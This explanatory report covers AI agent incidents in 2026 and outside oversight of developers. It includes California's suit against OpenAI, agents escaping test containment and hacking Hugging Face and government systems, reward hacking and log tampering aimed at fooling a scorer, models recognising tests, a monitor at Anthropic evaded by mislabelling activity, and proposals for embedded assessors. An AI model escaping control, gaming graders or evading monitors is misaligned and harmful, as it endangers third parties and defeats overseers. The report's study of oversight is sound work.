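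The deception claim concerns OpenAI's assurances about strict control, constant oversight, robust monitoring and secure environments. Bonta's office alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing when it had evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. Showing that the safeguards failed would not be enough for the state to win this claim, since a company can honestly describe a safeguard that later fails. What OpenAI's staff knew in May and June will probably matter a great deal.

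The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to An ninh Thủ đô's *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report on the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks, though Bonta's wording could give that impression. Some may have been trivial, but others plainly were not. The complaint describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information, and a breach of OpenAI's own systems in which agents gained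 administrator-level access.

Bonta's office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. The office served a subpoena at the end of September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). It says the company has answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outside parties. In the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, the office says the full scope of the problem is still unknown because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

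OpenAI denies this. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state disagrees about severity, citing a June incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Pusateri also told CBS News that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Other companies have had similar incidents, but those don't affect whether OpenAI's assurances were accurate.

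No court has ruled on any of these allegations. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on November 22. News coverage since then mentions no further filing by either side.

The fines could be small. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, so if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two OpenAI entities named in the suit would owe $400,000 in total. But the court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that gathering evidence for a trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. That account would help outsiders judge OpenAI's claims whichever side won, but they probably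 wouldn't get it if the two sides settled first.

Bonta relies heavily on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the number of incidents and the October report about disabled monitoring. Lawyers at other AI companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. A government can reduce that temptation by requiring disclosure, as California has begun to do for serious incidents, because staying quiet would then break the law too.

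### Anthropic's pledge and its own breaches

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise. The company had promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, to pause training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safety measures fell behind their capabilities.

Anthropic announced the change itself and gave several reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that a pause was necessary. Politicians had turned against regulation. Some of the safeguards that the policy required for future models looked nearly impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said that it could have kept the old promise by defining the required safeguards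 loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

Anthropic deserves some credit for that last point, since quietly redefining "adequate" would have made it look more consistent and told the public less. But it already had competitors in 2023, and the promise was valuable because it applied even when stopping would hurt the company. Anthropic never publicly invoked the promise in the 29 months it was in force, and withdrew it as its models were approaching thresholds that might have triggered it. Anyone relying on it for protection against a reckless race would have lost that protection at about the time they began to need it. A voluntary promise like this is better evidence of what a company currently hopes to do than of what it will do under pressure.

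*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) covers Anthropic's July 30 disclosure that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests the company had misconfigured, the earliest in April. Harmful software from one model, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. These cases involved far fewer agents than the Hugging Face attack but had the same basic cause, a developer's mistaken belief that it had confined a test. According to Axios, Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during testing.

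Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks after Hugging Face went public and nine days after OpenAI admitted its role. The timing suggests that the attack led other companies either to check their own tests or to disclose problems they already knew about. The second would reflect worse on Anthropic, but the dates alone don't show which is right.

The table shows when the public learned of the main incidents in 2026. The information about the government websites, which belong to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, comes from CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

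| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned | Who disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 16 | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's responsibility for the attack | July 11–13 | July 21 | OpenAI |
| Warnings that OpenAI missed | May and June | August | OpenAI |
| Three breaches by Anthropic's models | From April | July 30 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents' activity on US government websites | Summer | Late September | OpenAI |
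| Escape during an OpenAI training run | September 20 | By September 25 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's total of more than 80 losses of control | Dates not public | November 16 | California |

The companies disclosed most of these incidents themselves, but only after Hugging Face had drawn public attention to the problem. Reuters reports that AI firms have often disclosed escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. OpenAI has become faster at disclosing escapes. On September 16 it published a framework for reporting such incidents, in which it promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", and it disclosed the next escape within five days. But if the state's account of the 80 incidents is accurate, many older ones were still secret two months later.

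### When companies held back

Developers have also given up time, and at least one product, for safety. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The two-week pause covered training for models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. After the September 20 escape, it said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, and would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked this second pause to the agents' activity on government websites, while the Press Trust of India linked it to the escape.

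Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI has not said what any of this cost. The pauses delayed future models, but the company kept selling the ones it had. Citing unnamed sources, Axios reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue had reached nearly $70 billion by the end of September. Another outlet had put it at more than $40 billion in August. If those figures are roughly right, the pauses did little visible harm to the business. Shelving a new flagship model probably cost more, because customers who wanted the best available system could turn to a rival such as Anthropic, which had released Claude Opus 5.5 that same month.

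Outside pressure preceded each of these decisions. Hugging Face had exposed the attack a month before OpenAI announced its first pause. By late August, several state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company. By the end of September, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry.

The shelved model is still the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests before any customer was exposed to it, and gave up a release planned for the following month although no regulator had ordered it to stop. It may have acted out of concern for the public, out of fear of what a second major attack would do to a company already under investigation, or both. If it acted mainly because of outside scrutiny, it may be less cautious once that scrutiny ends.

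On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had already admitted the three breaches by then, so here too the restraint followed public embarrassment. Anthropic has not published the cost of the pause, but it released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day and Opus 5.5 three weeks later, so its customers probably noticed little. The episode complicates the story of the dropped pledge, because the company paused part of its work six months after giving up its promise to pause. However, it alone decided how much to stop and when to start again.

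The companies have also published findings that made them look bad. Anthropic disclosed the long lapse in its bioweapon filters and raised its rating of the risk from misalignment. OpenAI's August report on the attack included evidence that the company may have trained its agents into some of the behaviour behind it. During one training run, the agents increasingly looked for weaknesses in their environment when their proper tools failed, and the training sometimes rewarded them for it. In one case, an agent obtained the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received full credit.

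Outsiders would have struggled to discover any of this. A developer that wanted only to reassure people could have left it out, so these admissions are good evidence that the companies do not hide everything. They brought Anthropic some unwelcome headlines, and OpenAI's disclosures may do it much more harm in court. But they don't show that the companies would publish something worse, such as evidence that a model already on sale was dangerous. OpenAI also left the instructions it had given the agents out of its report. Forlini considers this a notable omission, and OpenAI did not respond when she asked about the instructions.

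### Claims about benefit

Anthropic said on September 23 that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. Developers have this kind of result in mind when they talk about AI speeding up science, so it matters how much Claude contributed. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a research group in Copenhagen objected that it had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

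Both sides could be telling the truth. Anthropic claimed that Claude "helped", and an assistant can help with work that others have nearly finished. The size of the benefit depends on how much sooner the discovery came because of Claude. If the Copenhagen group would have published the same result six months later, Claude brought one discovery forward by at most six months. That could still be valuable, especially if Claude did the same for thousands of research groups. No independent body has publicly ruled on who deserves the credit. The public heard about the group's work because its members spoke up, which not every scientist in their position would do.

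Developers make many of their most specific claims about software, where results are easier to measure. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic reported that in May 2026, 14 months after the prediction, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems. The forecast was too fast even for the company best placed to fulfil it, but it was much closer than many people would have guessed in early 2025, when Claude wrote only a few percent of that code.

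The share of code that AI writes shows how much people use it, but is weak evidence of how much more useful software they produce. An independent study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and found no corresponding increase in downloads (described by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026).

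The gap has several possible explanations. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix what breaks, so writing code faster shortens only part of the job. More releases may not lead to more downloads if users already have enough software. The benefit may also take time to appear, or may come as better quality, which these measures don't capture. The study therefore doesn't show that AI coding tools are a disappointment, and a 30% increase in releases would be a large gain in most industries. But treating the increase in activity as the size of the benefit would have overestimated it by a factor of six.

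Customers' impressions are also an unreliable substitute for measurement. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with them. Models have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is no longer reliable, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason for caution about the testimonials that companies publish when they launch a model.

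Amodei's larger hopes for medicine have barely been tested. A disputed enzyme and a rise in software releases are weak evidence for or against them.

### What this record cannot settle

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so nobody's estimate of the chance of one has faced a real test. Even several years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence, because experts who disagree widely about the risk can all expect most years to pass without one. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 10% a year, another puts it at 0.1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. After a year without a catastrophe, she should still think there is a 47% chance that the more pessimistic expert is right. After five such years, she should think there is a 37% chance.

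The incidents of 2026 are more informative about safeguards. Two leading companies were wrong about whether particular tests were contained, and one of them missed signs of trouble for weeks. Any estimate of catastrophic risk that assumes developers can reliably confine and monitor their models should therefore be higher. How much higher is a matter of judgement, because escaping from a test is very different from seizing lasting control of something important, and nobody knows how often the first would lead to the second.

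Disclosed incidents are also a poor sample of all incidents. An attack on another company is likely to become public because the victim notices it, but an agent that misbehaves inside a developer's own network may leave no trace that outsiders could find. Companies that look harder for problems will find and report more of them, so a developer that has disclosed many incidents may be more careful than one that has disclosed few. The evidence of restraint is also skewed, because a company has good reason to announce a pause but no reason to announce that it considered one and decided against it.

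A regulator could estimate how many incidents are missing from a developer's list by comparing it with incidents that outside researchers found independently. Ecologists count fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Suppose a developer knows of 80 losses of control and outside researchers find 12. If eight of those 12 are already on the developer's list, the developer has probably found about two thirds of all incidents, which suggests a total of around 120. The true number would be higher if some incidents were so obvious that both groups were bound to find them. The regulator would need the developer's full list to make even this rough estimate, and according to Bonta's office, OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knows of.

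## What outside assessors have been able to check

An independent assessor is a person or body outside an AI company that examines its models, practices or claims. Until 2026, companies let most assessors question a model over the internet, usually shortly before release, and the assessors reported what it could do and how it behaved. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to validate safety claims and guard against blind spots. But an assessor who sees only the finished model learns little about how the company trained it or how its own staff use it.

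### What a finished model doesn't show

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model, to a version without the usual guardrails and to the model's written reasoning, and also answered a questionnaire. On June 26, the date of METR's post, agents inside OpenAI found a way to take full control of the store they downloaded software from, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Questioning the model remotely could not have revealed this.

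That investigation was about the July attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so outside testing done only before releases would not have covered that model.

During training, a model may learn to scheme, that is, to seem to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another aim. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that signs of this may be visible halfway through training but not at the end, because the model has stopped writing such thoughts down or has learned to phrase them innocently. Models can also learn to notice tests. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, points out that a model that can both deceive people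 and recognise a test could look harmless to assessors and behave differently afterwards.

Apollo Research proposes that assessors examine the whole training run, including versions of the model saved along the way, its attempts at training tasks, the rewards it received, and what the developer did when warning signs appeared.

A company's internal safeguards are just as hard to judge from outside. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of the systems that monitor its internal agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing one software setting mislabelled an agent's activity, so the monitors ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

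### Designs for closer inspection

Before any company had agreed to host embedded evaluators for long (OpenAI calls them embedded assessors), researchers had begun to work out how much an outsider would need to see.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", which depend on how much an auditor has to take on trust. At level 1, which the paper describes as the industry's best practice at the time, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more confidential information and examine the company as a whole. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and, soon, level 2 for the most advanced, because levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. So even a company that followed the paper's near-term recommendations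 might still be able to deceive its auditor.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. A developer can change a model or the software around it at any time, so part of an audit may become misleading within days.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, organise their September proposal around seven questions that a company and its assessors should settle before they start.

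| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on those agents, model alignment | All three at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of staff who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after events, or unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
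| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | All agreed in advance |
| What do they publish? | Anything from nothing to a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or the government | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government |

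Assessors with excellent access help the public little if they cannot publish, and a quarterly report is of little use if the company chose every document it is based on. Charnock and colleagues propose letting a developer redact sensitive information, but the assessors would keep control of the text and say whether a redaction affected their conclusions.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18. They set five conditions:

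- Independence: a company should not own its evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.
- Variety: it should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them disagree in public.
- Transparency: evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the board.
- Protection: a company should not be able to punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions by suing them or cutting off their funds.
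- Access: evaluators should see what senior staff doing comparable risk assessments see, and be able to talk to employees one to one.

Some of the signatories run organisations that evaluate AI, so they would gain work and influence if companies accepted the letter's conditions. That is a reason to examine the conditions on their merits, but most resemble rules that already apply to financial auditors.

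### Following one claim to a verdict

In its current work at OpenAI, Apollo starts from four claims the company would like to be able to make and looks for evidence that would confirm or refute them. The claims are that training did not reward models for subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

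Apollo and OpenAI first have to agree on what counts as an attempt, which models the claim covers and over what period. How they define an attempt could decide the result. When agents in the Hugging Face attack tampered with their own logs, the only reason they gave, according to Wijk and colleagues, was to fool the automated scorer, not the people running the test. One assessor might call that subversion and another cheating in an exam. If the two sides chose a definition after seeing the records, OpenAI could argue for one that supported its claim.

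The obvious evidence is the list of incidents that OpenAI's monitors have flagged, but an empty list would be reassuring only if the monitors work. Suppose they cover 90% of what internal agents do and catch 80% of the attempts they cover, so they catch 72% of all attempts. The chance of an empty list would then be 28% after one attempt and about 0.2% after five, if the monitors had an independent chance of catching each. But if all five agents had used the same gap, like the one METR found at Anthropic, the monitors would have missed every attempt.

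Apollo would therefore need to test the monitors, for example by staging attempts and counting how many they catch. It could also read a random sample of agents' records. If it found no attempts in a sample of 3,000 tasks, it could be 95% confident that agents made them in fewer than about one task in 1,000. Across a million tasks, there could still have been as many as 1,000 attempts.

The sample has to come from a complete set of records, or the company could leave out the worst ones. Wijk and colleagues had a good way of checking this, which was to pick 100 of the messages the agents had sent one another and look in the records they had for the agent that wrote each. They judged that the agents in those records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message traffic.

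Employees may know about incidents that the monitors missed. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an agent switched off a monitor in October. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but they might not know that the missing information refuted the claim.

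One clear attempt would refute the claim that "our models have not tried to subvert us", but no number of clean records could prove it. At best, Apollo could honestly report that it had found no attempts by particular models over a particular period, using monitors that caught a stated share of staged attempts. That finding would be much narrower, but readers would know how far to trust it.

### Six days at OpenAI

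The Hugging Face investigation was the first time outsiders examined a major incident from inside OpenAI. Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They write that both return visits greatly deepened their understanding and led them to revise their report, which suggests that a report based on only the first two days would have been much weaker.

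OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, and both sides agreed on seven questions, most of them about what the agents did and why. They agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether its planned fixes were adequate, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could therefore describe the attack in detail without judging whether OpenAI had been careless.

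The outside assessors could not question the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data and often got it. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and described them as forthcoming.

The biggest constraint was the volume of material. The investigators had about 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and 1,300 transcripts, many of them too long for a person to read in the time available. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. About 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had run on the same model.

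The investigators acknowledge that their AI agents made mistakes that nobody caught for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying. They could not rule out that the model had lied to them, and worried that reading about agents colluding might have encouraged it to collude too. Using another company's model would have reduced that worry, but OpenAI might not have wanted to show its records to a competitor. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues write in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that assessors everywhere struggle to read what agents produce, and that their tools for doing so need evaluating too.

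OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. The investigation was short and restricted, but it was still much better than none because the investigators corrected the company's first account of why the agents had attacked.

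### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

On September 12, Altman matched Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators and promised them access comparable to that of an employee studying the same question. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15, and OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16.

METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI each have a team of six, which makes them easy to compare. The table takes METR's terms from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and Apollo's from Mowshowitz and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

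| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Contact with staff | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Information that is infeasible to provide, a security risk or valuable intellectual property |
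| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, including evidence |

METR's terms give it access much closer to an employee's. Anthropic gave METR company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Apollo has a similar right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. But "intellectual property" could cover a great deal at an AI company. Apollo's work also lasts only four months.

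Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators and gives the best terms to the top one, which contains only METR. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the bottom tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. According to Infobae, Anthropic holds that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restriction. SecureBio does not have that freedom to publish, although Anthropic says it will consider giving the organisation more access and broader publication rights after the review.

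Anthropic also seems to have agreed to these terms only after some resistance. Reuters reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, permit prompt publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

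Six people may be too few to assess AI risks at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that a team of six will spend most of its time keeping up with the company's paperwork. He points out that the large banks Anthropic uses as a comparison have whole teams of resident examiners. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, since METR could find serious problems in the areas it examines and still miss others.

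OpenAI's other three agreements are also narrow. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the work is less extensive than METR had proposed. A wider assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on further agreement. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight weeks of broader follow-up work in early 2027. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs, and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

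Critics said this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support the magazine's account of the limits.

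Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but notes that none of the four will check whether the company follows its own safety rules, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He also quotes three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he saw assessors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why they had to when Altman had already promised much more. The three may hold a grudge against OpenAI, but they also worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation and knew how the company treated outsiders.

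OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, wrote that OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Assessors have real access, much of it new, but by OpenAI's own description the first phase falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". An employee studying the same question would not need permission to speak to a colleague. The lack of an industry standard does not explain the gap, because Altman had already chosen a standard when he made the pledge.

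### Who the assessors depend on

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days. They could not have covered so much material without it, so they depended on OpenAI for their tools as well as their access.

Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has closer financial ties to the company it assesses. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. That appears to break the AI Evaluator Forum's rule against other significant business between a company and its evaluators. Anthropic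 acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund this work, and says it is discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but assessors may find it harder to criticise a company that has offered them a lot of money.

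People also move between AI companies and the organisations that assess them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Such experience helps an assessor know where to look, but an assessor who hopes to join a company may hesitate to embarrass it. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they examined. Brundage and colleagues want similar waiting periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and their auditors.

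Arthur Andersen's failure at Enron is a warning about these ties. Andersen had much of the access that AI assessors now want. Its auditors had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Andersen. In February 2001, ten months before Enron collapsed, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. Soon afterwards, Andersen took a partner who had objected to Enron's accounting off the work because Enron had complained about him. Fear of losing the client was a bigger problem at Andersen than lack of access.

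The comparison with Andersen and Enron fits Accenture better than METR, because Anthropic pays Accenture and does other business with it, as Enron did with Andersen. METR has no fees to lose, but it could lose its access, which puts it in a weaker position than Andersen. American law required Enron to have an independent auditor, so if Andersen had walked out, Enron would have had to find another one and explain why. An AI company that fell out with METR could end the arrangement and, in most places, carry on without a replacement. Charnock and colleagues suggest that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the assessors publish. A company could use such a clause to suppress the findings the public most needed.

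Assessors have addressed some of these worries. Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest, and says it refuses work that would misrepresent its results. METR discloses the conditions it works under, even unflattering ones. In June, it noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. In August, OpenAI could redact non-public information from the Hugging Face report, and in October METR got Anthropic to give up any veto. That is considerable progress in four months, although at two different companies.

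These rules do more to protect an assessor's honesty than its chances of being hired again, because no code of conduct can make a company invite a critic back. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a government-backed body that could withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. Until something like that exists, readers of an assessment should look at who chose the assessor and what would have happened to it if its conclusion had been harsher.

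### Which claims an assessor can verify

A risk-benefit claim has four parts (harm, benefit, safeguards and acceptability), and safeguards are the easiest for an assessor to check. METR found a gap in a monitor at Anthropic by trying to evade the monitor. An assessor with enough access can also find out whether staff respond to alarms, which was the weak point at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. But testing can show only that a safeguard works against the attacks someone thought to try.

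Assessors can check some of a developer's claims about harm by testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon, or by searching the model's records for signs of misalignment. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from those findings is much harder. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative about a model outside the test settings. An assessor inside Anthropic could confirm that the company carried out the experiments and training reviews behind its "very unlikely" estimate of severe hidden misalignment. The assessor would still have to judge whether that work justifies the estimate, but a second judgement from someone with nothing to gain would be valuable.

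Neither company has asked these assessors to examine benefits. Outsiders can do this, as the studies of AI and programmers' productivity show, but they need different data and skills. To test a claim about faster drug discovery, for example, an assessor would have to follow laboratories that use a model and compare them with similar ones that don't, and the developer's training records would hardly help.

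Even with full access, an assessor could not verify that a risk is acceptable. METR could check whether Anthropic had followed its own rules for accepting risk, or whether Anthropic's board had seen the evidence before a release. But METR would have no more right than Anthropic to accept the risk on the public's behalf.
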